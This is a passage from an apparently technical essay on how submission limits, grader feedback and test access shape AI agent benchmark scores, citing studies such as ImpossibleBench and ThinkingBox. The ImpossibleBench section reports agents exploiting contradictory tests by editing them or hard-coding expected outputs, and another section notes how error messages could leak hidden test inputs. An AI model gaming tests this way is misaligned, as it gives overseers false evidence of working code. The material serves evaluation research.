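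Under the same rule, the grader for the ten-test task reports the number of tests passed only when it exceeds the agent's previous best. The agent's recorded best can then only rise or stay level, which leaves far fewer possible histories. Over three submissions, a guesser can reach 66 answers instead of 111, and over ten, 92,378 instead of about 1.1 billion.

The Ladder protects a leaderboard less well when one competitor has several accounts, because each account collects its own replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Leftover files that carry replies from one agent run to the next weaken the protection in the same way.

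Another defence is to use different data for the final grade than for the replies. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) describes this for programming assignments in which students may use AI freely. A server runs each submitted program on a hidden development set but releases only a summary, such as pass or fail, a coarse score band or a leaderboard position. Each student gets the same number of submissions, and the final grade comes from a separate evaluation. This suits tasks with many possible test cases, but it can't help when the agent must name one branch, because the replies and the final grade would then be based on the same answer.

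### When the answer key decides when to stop

Feedback also produced misleading gains in the self-correction experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised, where researchers used the correct answer to decide when a model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues repeated some of these experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model answered a question, then criticised and revised its answer for up to two rounds, but only while the answer was wrong.

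On CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% by criticising its own answers and stopping once it was correct. A calculated baseline kept the model's first answer if it was correct and otherwise guessed at random among the remaining options, also stopping at the correct one. Of the 24.2% of questions that GPT-3.5 first got wrong, a quarter would be right after one guess among four options, and a third of the rest after a second guess among three. That brings the baseline to 87.9%, almost as high as self-correction. For GPT-4, random guessing did better than self-correction, with 91.0% against 85.5%. After four rounds, random guessing would get every question right because it would have tried every option.

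They then had the models revise for two rounds without using the correct answers to decide when to stop. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%, and GPT-4's fell from 82.0% to 80.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% when they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, but fell to 89.0% when they didn't.

These models date from 2023, and their scores don't show what current models can do, but the flaw in the procedure doesn't depend on the model. The grader let the model revise only its wrong answers, so the score could rise but not fall. The score doesn't show whether the model's criticism of its own answers contributed to any increase.

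### UK AISI's experiment with repeated submissions

More recently, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) varied the grader's reply while holding other conditions fixed. It tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. These were Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions across many subjects), FrontierMath, HealthBench (medical conversations scored against physicians' criteria), SWE-Bench Pro (software repair tasks) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks).

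Each model made five runs at each task in each of two conditions. In the first, the grader replied "Your answer has been saved" to every submission, and the run continued whether the answer was right or wrong. In the second, the grader told the model when it was wrong, and a correct submission ended the run without a message. In both conditions, after any submission that didn't end the run, a prompt asked the model to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. Each run was limited to 999 submissions and to a maximum of 5 to 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the benchmark. A run also ended if a separate language model judged that three or more consecutive submissions were equivalent.

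HealthBench answers earn partial credit, so in the second condition the grader reported the number of points out of the maximum. Only full marks would have ended a run, and no run achieved them. For this comparison, the researchers counted a HealthBench run as a pass if its best submission scored above the median of 0.38.

The table shows how much the pass rate rose from the first submission to its highest level, counting a run as passed once any submission was correct. The last column shows how many submissions it took to reach 90% of that rise.

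| Benchmark | Tasks | Gain with "saved" replies (points) | Gain with correctness feedback (points) | Average gain (points) | Submissions for 90% of the gain ("saved" / feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 14 / 5 |
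| FrontierMath | 12 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3 / 3 |

Repeated submission raised the pass rate on every benchmark, but correctness feedback made a statistically significant difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. With only twelve tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on FrontierMath. On Humanity's Last Exam, the pass rate rose from about 24% on first submissions to about 33% with "saved" replies and about 50% with correctness feedback.

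How runs ended helps explain the difference. When the grader replied "saved", 98% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. A model told "wrong" had a reason to try another answer, which took little work on this benchmark because models had no tools and answers were short. Successful runs did not take fewer submissions with feedback, and on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro they took slightly more. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that feedback can keep a model searching when it would otherwise have settled on an answer.

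TerminalBench runs, by contrast, often used up their token budget, including about a third of the runs with "saved" replies. With feedback, agents needed 5 submissions instead of 14 to reach 90% of the gain, but the effect on the final pass rate was not significant.

### What the answer key contributed

On the four benchmarks with pass-or-fail marking, the only feedback a model could receive on an answer was "wrong", because a correct submission ended the run. A grader that replied "wrong" to every submission without checking it would have sent each model the same messages up to its first correct submission, so the pass rates under any-submission scoring would have been the same. The extra 16 points on Humanity's Last Exam therefore came from telling models to keep trying and counting a run as a pass if any submission matched the answer key.

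The "saved" condition hides the result from the model, but the evaluator still uses the answer key to credit a run if any of its submissions was correct. A model that submits the right answer second and then replaces it with a wrong one gets full credit, although a user would have been left with the wrong answer. The 9.3-point gain without feedback therefore doesn't measure how well models correct themselves.

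McFadyen and colleagues checked this by rescoring the "saved" runs on their first or last submission, which they consider arguably closer to real use. Pass rates fell on most benchmarks, and most sharply on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct answer kept it. That can be true only of last-submission scoring, because counting only the first submission removes the 12.7-point gain that came after it. They don't report the size of these changes. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among a run's submissions recovered much of the drop in pass rates on some benchmarks, which suggests that models can sometimes make this choice themselves.

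### Search or lucky guesses

The study doesn't separate answers that models worked out from answers they guessed, though its appendix describes three precautions. One was to remove multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, because a model could guess its way through the options. The remaining questions can still have a small number of plausible answers. If a question has 25, a model that makes 13 different guesses has a 52% chance of finding the right one.

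One comparison of model generations counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of the model's runs solved it, to exclude lucky successes. With five runs per task, this rule works well when lucky guesses are rare. A model that guesses correctly in 1% of its runs would meet the requirement on about 0.1% of tasks. The rule works less well when guessing often succeeds within a run. A model that guesses correctly in 20% of its runs would meet the requirement on 26% of tasks, and one that can try every plausible answer within a run would meet it every time.

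They also checked the language model that graded Humanity's Last Exam against two stronger models. The grader accepted one of 2,186 incorrect submissions (about 0.05%), so false passes can explain very little of the gain. It rejected 22 of 184 correct submissions (12%), so some of the apparent improvement could come from resubmitting an answer that was already correct. If the same rate held for first submissions, this could account for at most about three points of the gain in either condition. The real amount is probably smaller, because nearly all of the grader's errors came from three of the 20 questions in the check, and the grader might reject reworded answers to those questions too.

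None of these checks compares the models with a guesser under the same submission rules. An evaluator could list the answers a model submits after its first failure on each question, then ask a second model that hasn't seen the first model's work to name as many plausible answers as it can. If the second list contains the correct answer about as often as the first, the later submissions show little beyond persistence.

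### One long run or several short ones

Evaluators can use the same amount of compute for one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by dividing each benchmark's token limit equally among one, two, five or ten runs and counting a task as solved if any run solved it.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs, each with a tenth of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
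| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Ten short runs did much better than one long run on the two question-answering benchmarks, where an agent loses little by starting over. On the other three, where an agent has to build up work in its environment, ten short runs overtook one long run only near the full token budget. Newer models gained less from extra runs, and on FrontierMath the three most recent did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

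This comparison combines runs from the "saved" and feedback conditions. The researchers justify this by noting that a run's first submission comes before any feedback, but their calculation also credits later submissions, which depend on the reply. On Humanity's Last Exam, the one-run figure of 41.7% is about midway between the 33% with "saved" replies and the 50% with feedback. The figures therefore don't describe either reply rule on its own. They also use the answer key to select again, this time among ten runs.

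### Larger token budgets and newer models

The experiment also raised the token limit from typical published values to the study's maximum. This added about 12 points on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but only about one point on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, so the effect of a larger budget depends on what the grader reveals.

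Newer models solved more tasks, though not always with fewer tokens, and on every benchmark except HealthBench they were more consistent on the tasks they could solve. They tended to gain less from repeated submission on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, probably because they solved more tasks on the first try, although six models are too few to establish a trend. For two cybersecurity benchmarks, the researchers used existing data from a single feedback condition, so those results don't show what feedback contributed.

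They recommend that evaluators report scores over a range of token budgets, state the submission and feedback rules, and compare models under the same rules. Published results often omit these details. Of the 61 sources they reviewed, 46% didn't specify how many submissions were allowed per run.

### Separating the reply from the extra submission

An evaluation that offers a second submission usually gives the agent feedback as well as another attempt. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that grades agents' work against hidden checklists, can be run with one submission or two. A submission passes only if it satisfies every item. In the two-submission version, an agent that fails the first time gets feedback based on the checklist and can revise its work once. The one-submission version gives no diagnosis.

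If an agent scores higher when it gets a diagnosis and a second submission, the gain could come from the diagnosis or from the extra attempt. A third condition, in which the agent learns only that its first submission failed, would separate the two effects. The difference could be large. If the feedback lists which items failed on a twelve-item checklist, there are 4,095 possible replies. The agent can give a different second answer to each, so two submissions can reach up to 4,096 answers, compared with two if the only reply is "failed".

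Agents also collect different amounts of feedback under the same rules. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) compares two teams of language-model agents, one with assigned roles and one without. In the team with roles, a Reviewer decides whether an answer goes to the evaluator. The Reviewer turned down 75% of its opportunities to submit in later rounds, compared with 4% for the agent in the same position in the other team. The team with roles failed 316 runs, and in 84 of them it submitted no answer before the final grading, so it received no feedback.

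To check how far this mattered, the researchers cut each of the other team's runs short once it had received as many verdicts as the first team got on the same problem. This removes an obvious advantage from the team that asks for verdicts more often, though the researchers caution that it can't establish whether the two teams use feedback equally well. Evaluators comparing agents with different submission habits can make the same adjustment if the logs record every submission and reply.

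## Setting the number of submissions and choosing which one counts

A limit of one submission or fifty can suit the same task, depending on the claim the evaluation is meant to support about the agent. It helps to write that claim down first, because it determines the submission limit, what the agent is told after a failed submission, and which submission counts.

### Matching the rules to the claim

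Suppose a firm wants to know whether an agent will name the right branch every time, with nobody checking its work. Measuring this unaided reliability requires many runs, with one submission per run and no correctness feedback. An agent that passes 20 out of 20 runs may still fail one time in seven, since an agent with an 86% pass rate would pass all 20 about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 passes in a row.

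Other agents work with a checker, such as a project's tests or a colleague who reviews drafts. To claim that an agent does well in this setting, the evaluator gives it the feedback it would get in real use, for as many rounds as users would tolerate. The last submission should count, because that is the version the user keeps.

Evaluations of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, estimate how far a determined person could get with the agent. Missing a real ability is worse than overestimating one, so the evaluator allows many submissions and passes the run if any of them works. The feedback should still match what a real attacker would see.

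| Claim | Submissions per run | Reply after a failure | What counts | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does this reliably on its own | One | None | The only submission | Pass rate and pass^k over many runs |
| The agent does this with the checker its users have | As many rounds as users would allow | What that checker reports | The last submission | Pass rate at each limit |
| The agent might be able to do something dangerous | Many | What a real attacker would learn | Any submission | Pass rate or pass@k, next to the chance floor |

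A score measured under one row's settings is poor evidence for another row. An agent that solves 90% of tasks when allowed fifty submissions per task may be useless to someone who needs the first answer to be right, and an agent that solves 10% with a single submission may still be dangerous.

### Does a single submission understate ability?

People who favour allowing several submissions compare a single submission to an exam in which students can't revise their answers. They argue that competent people make slips, and that a test that penalises every slip measures care as much as ability. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 everyday assistant tasks, reports a case that fits this view. The agent has to pick a restaurant that every dinner guest can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that settle the budget and timing. In 531 attempts, agents chose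 the right restaurant 522 times but passed only 152 times. In 331 of the failures, the only fault was that the answer didn't name the required files. A user could ask where the information came from and would probably get a good reply. The 28.6% pass rate is therefore a poor measure of whether agents can find a suitable restaurant.

But the exam comparison has a weakness, because a student with one chance to hand in a paper can still reread and correct it first, and so can an agent with one submission. Allowing a single submission prevents only revision after grading. The dinner request also asked for the sources, so an agent that rereads it before submitting has everything it needs to pass.

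The opposing view is that unlimited submissions credit the agent with the grader's knowledge. This is clearest in the example of the five branches, where an agent that is told "wrong" often enough must end up at Derby. But the argument also applies to tasks that nobody could guess. If an agent produces twenty different reports and one is correct, the evaluator can find it with the answer key, but the user has no way to choose among them. When the agent acts on live records, the failed attempts also do damage, because a shop can't reset its database after nineteen botched refunds as an evaluator can.

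Both arguments depend on whether a checker exists outside the evaluation. If a user or attacker can tell a success from a failure, as with a program that must compile or a door that must open, then a success on the fortieth attempt still delivers the result, and scoring a single submission understates what the agent can do for them. Without such a checker, a late success shows that the agent can produce the right answer but not that anyone could use it. If there are also few possible answers, a late success isn't evidence of that ability either, because it could be a lucky guess.

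Agents should be able to correct formatting errors under any submission rule. If an agent writes "£412 thousand" where the grader needs a plain number, the grader can reject the reply as unreadable and let the agent resubmit without using up its limit. The rejection should depend only on the format, so that it reveals nothing about the answer and doesn't raise the probability of passing by guessing.

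### Setting a limit from a chance budget

A chance budget is the largest share of lucky passes that the designer will accept. Suppose the budget is 1% per task. A guesser that makes *k* different submissions among *N* equally likely answers passes with probability *k*/*N*, so the limit must satisfy

*k*/*N* < 1/100, or *k* < *N*/100.

Applied to questions about the five-branch firm, the rule gives very different limits.

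| Question | Plausible answers | Highest limit within the 1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Which branch sold the most? | 5 | None |
| How do the five branches rank by sales? | 120 | 1 |
| On which day of the year did the firm sell the most? | 365 | 3 |
| What were Derby's sales, to the penny? | About 90 million | About 900,000 |

With five options, no submission limit works, so the designer has to change the answer format, for example by asking for the ranking or the exact total. If the question must stay as it is, the designer can ask it about three firms with different data and give credit only when all three answers are right. With one submission per firm, a blind guesser passes 0.8% of the time. Asking about the same firm three times would not help as much, because a guesser that always picks Derby would get all three answers right or all three wrong.

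The limit of three submissions for naming the best sales day of the year assumes that all days are equally likely. Shops sell most in December, so a guesser might have a 5% chance of naming the right day at the first attempt, and even a limit of one submission would then be too high to keep the chance of a lucky guess under 1%. It is safer to add up the probabilities of the guesser's *k* most likely answers and raise *k* only while the sum stays under 1%.

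Other choices also raise a guesser's chance of passing. If the evaluator makes *m* runs of *k* submissions each and passes the task when any run succeeds, that chance is roughly *mk*/*N*. Keeping it below 1% with ten runs of three submissions requires more than 3,000 plausible answers. If the grader returns more than "wrong", the number of answers a guesser can reach replaces *k* in the formula. A grader that reports how many of ten tests passed lets a guesser reach 111 answers in three submissions, so even a single run would require more than 11,100 plausible answers.

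Allowing a 1% chance of a lucky pass on each task is acceptable for an average score, since it adds at most one lucky pass per hundred tasks on average. It is too high for claiming that an agent solved at least one dangerous task, because a guesser with a 1% chance on each of a hundred tasks would pass at least one 63% of the time. To keep that figure below 5%, the chance per task must fall to about 0.05%, so the submission limit must be under *N*/2,000.

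### Caps and penalties in programming contests

Programming contests have handled repeated submissions for decades with caps on their number and penalties for failures. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, sets no tight cap. It ranks teams by the number of problems solved and breaks ties by total time, adding 20 minutes for each rejected submission on a problem that the team eventually solves. Rejected submissions on unsolved problems add no time. Wrong submissions therefore affect a team's rank only among teams that solved the same number of problems.

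This makes the ICPC rule a weak defence if an evaluator reports only a pass rate. The pass rate under an ICPC penalty is the same as under unlimited free submissions. To deter guessing, the charge has to apply whether or not the agent succeeds in the end. Suppose a pass earns one point and every wrong submission costs *c* points. A guesser that gets right-or-wrong replies and keeps going until it finds the answer makes (*N* − 1)/2 wrong submissions on average, so its expected score is

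1 − *c*(*N* − 1)/2.

An agent that tries the options in turn until it finds the right one scores zero on average when *c* = 2/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of options and *c* is the penalty for each wrong submission. With five options, the penalty must be half a point, and a guesser that gives up early then scores below zero on average. A competent agent that makes one mistake before solving the task also loses half a point, which is a large penalty, and changing the answer format lowers an honest agent's score less.

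*CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined a limit on submissions with a penalty for failed ones. The researchers sent programs written by language models to Codeforces, a contest website, which judged them on its own tests, as it does for human contestants. Each model could make up to eight submissions on each of 387 problems. A failed submission incurred penalty points if the model later solved the problem, as on the site itself. The researchers did not penalize time, because they assumed that a model would answer within the first minute.

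They converted the results into an Elo rating, the type of score used in chess, so that models and people share a scale. They prefer it to pass@*n* because pass@*n* ignores how hard the problem was and treats a success on the first submission the same as one on the last. They acknowledge that the cap of eight submissions may make the ratings slightly underestimate the models' real ability. Their standard prompt doesn't include the verdict on any earlier program, so the eight submissions appear to be separate attempts rather than revisions. If so, the extra submissions measured how varied a model's solutions are, not how well it uses feedback.

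The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, caps submissions for each problem (at 50 in 2024) and credits a contestant's best result on each of the problem's subtasks. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a specialised model that OpenAI entered in 2024. The system wrote many more candidate programs than it could submit, and chose which to submit partly by running them on tests, including some it had generated itself. It finished near the middle of the human field, but reached gold-medal level when the contest rules were relaxed.

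An agent with thousands of candidate programs and a cap of 50 submissions must judge which ones are promising, a skill that would benefit users. If the cap is high enough to submit every candidate, the agent can rely on the contest's hidden tests to find the good ones. If its score rises under the higher cap, it had written better programs than it could pick out itself.

### The effect of a second submission in the Continual Learning Exam

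The *Continual Learning Exam* measured the effect of allowing two submissions instead of one, with rubric feedback in between. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments, called levels, and an agent must pass one level to unlock the next. A level has 27 checklist items on average. The feedback gives only the rubric category in which the agent fell short, much as a manager might say that the figures need work.

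The researchers ran 17 combinations of a model and a harness (the software loop around it) under both rules. Sixteen completed more levels with two submissions, and the median gain was 5.3 percentage points. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, rose from 42.2% to 47.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 in the same harness gained more, rising from 27.0% to 40.2% and from 8 fully completed tasks to 23. The extra submission raised the cost of the Opus 5 run from about $411 to $721.

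These gains combine the effects of the feedback and the extra submission. An agent that passes the first level on its second submission also reaches later levels, which can add to its total. The first level avoids this complication because every agent reaches it under both rules. There, the median pass rate with one submission was 55% and the median gain with two was 5.8 points, so most first-level failures remained failures. Each rule also had its own complete run, so ordinary variation between runs affects the difference. One combination did slightly worse with two submissions than with one.

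Blind guessing can't explain the gain, since an agent won't satisfy 27 checklist items by luck. An inconsistent grader could explain a little of it. When the automated grader marked the same work three times, 553 of 556 items got the same mark each time. But passing a level requires satisfying every item, and if the unstable items were spread evenly, about one level in seven would contain at least one. An agent that failed only because of such an item could pass by resubmitting the same work. Evaluators can test for this by regrading a sample of unchanged failed submissions and counting how many pass.

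### Any, first or last submission

If the evaluator logs every submission, they can calculate the any-, first- and last-submission scores from the same run. They can also calculate what the score would have been at any lower limit by ignoring later submissions, such as everything after the second or fifth. Reporting the scores at all of these limits is better than reporting only one.

Such rescoring can underestimate how well an agent would do under a lower limit, because an agent that knows it has ten submissions may use the first as a probe. Its first-submission score would then be lower than if it had known that only one would count. A designer whose claim rests on first answers should run a separate condition with one submission and state that limit in the instructions.

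Under last-submission scoring, the agent decides which answer counts, unless the run stops automatically on a correct submission. Any-submission scoring gives credit if any of the agent's answers matches the answer key, so the agent doesn't have to decide which one is right.

The same choice arises between runs, where pass@k corresponds to any-submission scoring. If an agent passes in one of three runs, someone still has to identify the successful run before it is useful. This step is unnecessary when an agent satisfies pass^k, because every run must pass.

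Published scores don't always use the same number of runs or the same rule for combining them. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports results on five benchmarks. Four of them give each task one run. The fifth, Claw-Eval, gives each task three runs and reports pass^3, the share of tasks passed on all three. A score of 50% on Claw-Eval is therefore quite different from 50% on one of the others.

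### Three runs per task in ShellBench

ShellBench shows how much the measures can differ for the same agent. Koc and colleagues tested 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, running each task three times in every setting. One model didn't run in one of the harnesses, which left 53,100 runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score. It passed 62.5% of single runs, at least one of a task's three runs 75.1% of the time, and all three 48.8% of the time. Across all the combinations tested, the averages on the same three measures were 44.4%, 61.2% and 28.2%.

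If Astra had the same 62.5% chance on every task and each run were independent, its pass@3 would be

1 − (1 − 0.625)³ = 94.7%,

and its pass^3 would be 0.625³ = 24.4%. The real pass@3 is much lower and the real pass^3 is twice as high. Success must be concentrated on certain tasks, which Astra nearly always passes, while it nearly always fails certain others.

The three published rates determine the full split. Let *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ be the shares of three-run groups with exactly one, two and three passes. Then *f*₃ = 48.8%, the three shares add up to 75.1%, and *f*₁ + 2*f*₂ + 3*f*₃ equals three times 62.5%. Solving these equations gives the last column of the table.

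| Passes in three runs | Expected with equal odds on every task | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| One | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| Two | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| Three | 24.4% | 48.8% |

About three quarters of the groups are all passes or all failures. Calculated from the same shares, Astra's chance of passing a fresh run is 86% on a task it has just passed and 23% on one it has just failed, compared with its 62.5% average. Someone who plans to rerun failed tasks should budget using the 23% rate.

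Part of the concentration comes from behavior that persists across fresh runs. On the dinner task, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed only because it didn't name its sources in eight of nine runs with the Codex harness, but in just one of nine with OpenClaw. More runs in Codex would mostly have repeated the omission.

The grader also adds randomness. A language model judges 90 of the 100 tasks, and when Koc and colleagues had it judge 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. This inconsistency raises pass@3 and lowers pass^3, because one lenient verdict can be enough to succeed on pass@3 and one harsh verdict is enough to fail pass^3. If the judge accepts a certain kind of faulty answer half the time, an agent that gives such an answer in all three runs gets at least one pass 87.5% of the time, but three passes only 12.5% of the time.

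### Twenty runs per task in ThinkingBox

The gap widens with more runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* introduced ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft and several universities, and gave each model 20 fresh runs on each of 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance, banking and consulting. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and changes records through software tools. Reviewers checked that the grader rejects an agent that does nothing, since such an agent could pass tasks in τ-bench.

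Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a post about the same benchmark, gives these results for three models.

| Model | One run | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

GPT-5.4 passed all 20 runs on 128 tasks and none on 45. On the other 334 it passed about 61% of the time, so on two thirds of the tasks a second run could reverse the result of the first. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 had similar single-run scores but differed greatly on the other measures. Kimi can do more of the tasks, but Opus does more of them reliably. A firm with a reliable checker might prefer Kimi, while one without would be better off with Opus. The paper's current version gives Opus 4.6 a lower single-run score, 32.1%, so the two no longer match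 on that measure, but a single pass rate still can't show this kind of difference.

The paper's newer results follow the same pattern. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, passed 51.7% of single runs and succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks, but its pass^20 was 10.9%. Claude Opus 5 had the best single-run score, 66.5%, and a pass^20 of 47.5%.

Pass^20 figures depend on how researchers estimate them. The formula from Yao and colleagues credits a task only if all 20 recorded runs passed. The ThinkingBox paper instead raises each task's observed pass rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 passes out of 20 contributes 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The paper's reason is that giving zero to every task with even one failure separates weaker models poorly. It acknowledges that its estimate is biased. The bias is upward, so for a task that an agent passes 80% of the time, the estimate averages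 6.0%, while the true chance of 20 straight passes is 1.2%.

Microsoft's figures match whole numbers of tasks, such as 128 out of 507, which fits the strict formula. Qwen's 10.9% (more precisely, 10.93%) doesn't match a whole number of tasks, so it must come from the other formula. The two sets of pass^20 scores are therefore not directly comparable.

Errors unrelated to the agent's ability can also break long streaks. The ThinkingBox paper counts software and connection errors as failed runs. If such errors hit 1% of runs, a perfect agent would pass all 20 only 82% of the time. The simulated customer also words its replies differently from run to run, so pass^20 here measures whether the agent can handle varied conversations. This is closer to what a firm needs than a test that repeats one fixed conversation.

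Lucky guesses can inflate pass@20, which counts a task as passed if at least one of 20 runs succeeds. A blind guesser choosing among five options would pass 98.8% of the time, so the measure is meaningful only when the chance of guessing correctly in a single run is close to zero. ThinkingBox largely meets this condition because its grader requires the exact final records.

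## Visible and hidden tests in coding tasks

On most coding tasks, a blind guess almost never produces a working program, so most undeserved passes are false passes, in which an incorrect program passes the tests. How often this happens depends on how much the tests check, what the agent can learn about them, and how many versions it can try.

### Three test arrangements

Suppose the firm with five branches wants a function (a reusable piece of code) that takes any table of sales and returns the name of the best-selling branch. The grader runs the function on three tables, for which the correct answers are Derby, Leeds and Hull. An evaluator can set the agent's access to these tests in three ways.

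Under visible grading, the agent opens the test file, reads the three tables and the three expected names, writes the function and runs the tests. If one fails, it reads the failure message, edits the code and runs the tests again. It submits when all three pass, and the grader runs the same three tests. A limit of one submission therefore changes little. A pass means the code handles those three tables. A function that recognises each table and returns the stored name passes without adding up any sales. A function that adds up sales correctly but crashes when two branches tie also passes.

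Under verdict-only grading, the agent can't read the tests. It writes the function from the description and submits it, and the grader replies only "pass" or "fail". The agent can then revise and resubmit until it passes or reaches the submission limit. It can't copy the expected names from the tests, but it can use its submissions to settle questions that the description leaves open. If it isn't sure whether sales include goods that customers returned, it can submit a version of each kind and keep the one that passes. A pass means that at least one submitted version satisfied the tests. The grader must return only the verdict, because if it also returns the program's error messages, an agent can make its function print the table it receives and reveal the test inputs.

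Under single hidden grading, the agent can run other tests as often as it likes, such as the project's existing ones, examples in the task description or tests it writes itself. When it stops, the grader runs the hidden tests once and the run ends. A pass means the code satisfied tests that gave the agent no information while it worked. This is better evidence that the function would work on a fourth table than a pass under visible or verdict-only grading, although a faulty function still passes if the hidden tests miss its fault. SWE-bench normally works this way. The agent has the project's existing tests, and the grader adds those the developers wrote for the real repair.

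*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical setup for grading an agent's work once, with hidden tests. Its 110 tasks ask agents to restore missing features in games built with Unreal Engine 5. The agent works in one container, an isolated copy of the system. The grader starts a fresh container, replaces any test folder the agent left behind, and only then copies in the hidden tests. The researchers also searched the logs of 1,202 of the 1,210 graded runs for access to test or solution files and found none. In the other eight runs, the agent ran out of time without leaving a log.

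Hidden tests can still miss failures. In GameEngineBench, 64 submissions passed every check on a single copy of the game but failed the checks on a connected player's copy, so a grader without the second set of checks would have passed all 64.

### What test access and feedback change in ImpossibleBench

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured what agents gain from readable tests and repeated submissions. They altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written description, in some cases by requiring two different results from the same operation. They told agents to follow the description, so any pass is a false pass. To check the altered SWE-bench tasks, they tested the developers' original patch (a set of code changes) and an empty patch, which served as a null agent, and dropped every task that either patch passed.

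In the main experiments, agents could read, run and edit the tests and make up to ten submissions, with feedback about failed tests after each. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average pass rate across the models tested from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the tasks with contradictory tests. The researchers suggest that agents may be more inclined to exploit the tests after their honest attempts have failed.

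Both increases are far smaller than independent tries would produce. An agent that passes 33% of the time would pass at least once in ten independent tries 98% of the time. One likely reason is that the agents could run the tests before their first submission, so the grader's feedback gave them little new information. Another is that a model that declines to exploit a test once will probably decline again. The submission limit therefore matters less under visible grading than under verdict-only grading, where each submission gives the agent new information.

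Some of the three-point gain on ordinary tasks may also come from false passes, since allowing the same extra submissions produced more of them on the impossible tasks, but the experiment can't show how much.

Zhong and colleagues also let agents leave the feedback loop by submitting a set phrase that asks for human help. On the tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The option reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly. If a task may be faulty, an evaluator can offer this exit so that an agent with submissions left doesn't have to keep trying.

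Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on the impossible tasks close to zero, but it also lowered the pass rate on ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored the ordinary pass rate and prevented test editing, but agents could still write code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected result.

Some of the performance lost by hiding tests may have little to do with programming skill. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an inspection of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, which found that 10% of the descriptions lacked necessary information, such as a required name or the exact wording of a message. An agent has to guess these details unless it can copy them from the tests. Adding them to the description fixes this without revealing the tests.

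### Why retries multiply false passes

A simple model shows how retrying affects the share of passes that are wrong. Let *q* be the chance that one try produces correct code that passes, and *f* the chance that it produces wrong code that passes. A try passes with probability *q* + *f*, so the wrong share of passes is

*f*/(*q* + *f*).

If the agent stops at its first pass, this share is the same on a given task however many tries it gets, because each try that ends the search is wrong with the same probability. But the chance that the search ends at all keeps rising. After up to *k* tries, the chance of a false pass is

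*f*/(*q* + *f*) × [1 − (1 − *q* − *f*)^*k*].

Retries do change the wrong share across a set of tasks, because they add more passes on hard tasks than on easy ones. For example, two tasks could both have *f* = 0.02, while a try produces correct code 60% of the time on the easy one and 1% of the time on the hard one.

| | Passes with one try | Wrong passes with one try | Passes with up to 20 tries | Wrong passes with up to 20 tries |
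|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task (*q* = 0.6) | 62% | 2% | nearly 100% | 3.2% |
| Hard task (*q* = 0.01) | 3% | 2% | 45.6% | 30.4% |
| Average | 32.5% | 2% | 72.8% | 16.8% |

With one try, 2 of every 32.5 passes are false, or about 6%. With twenty tries, 16.8 of every 72.8 are false, or about 23%, although the tests are no weaker. The hard task accounts for slightly more than half of the added passes and 96% of the added false ones.

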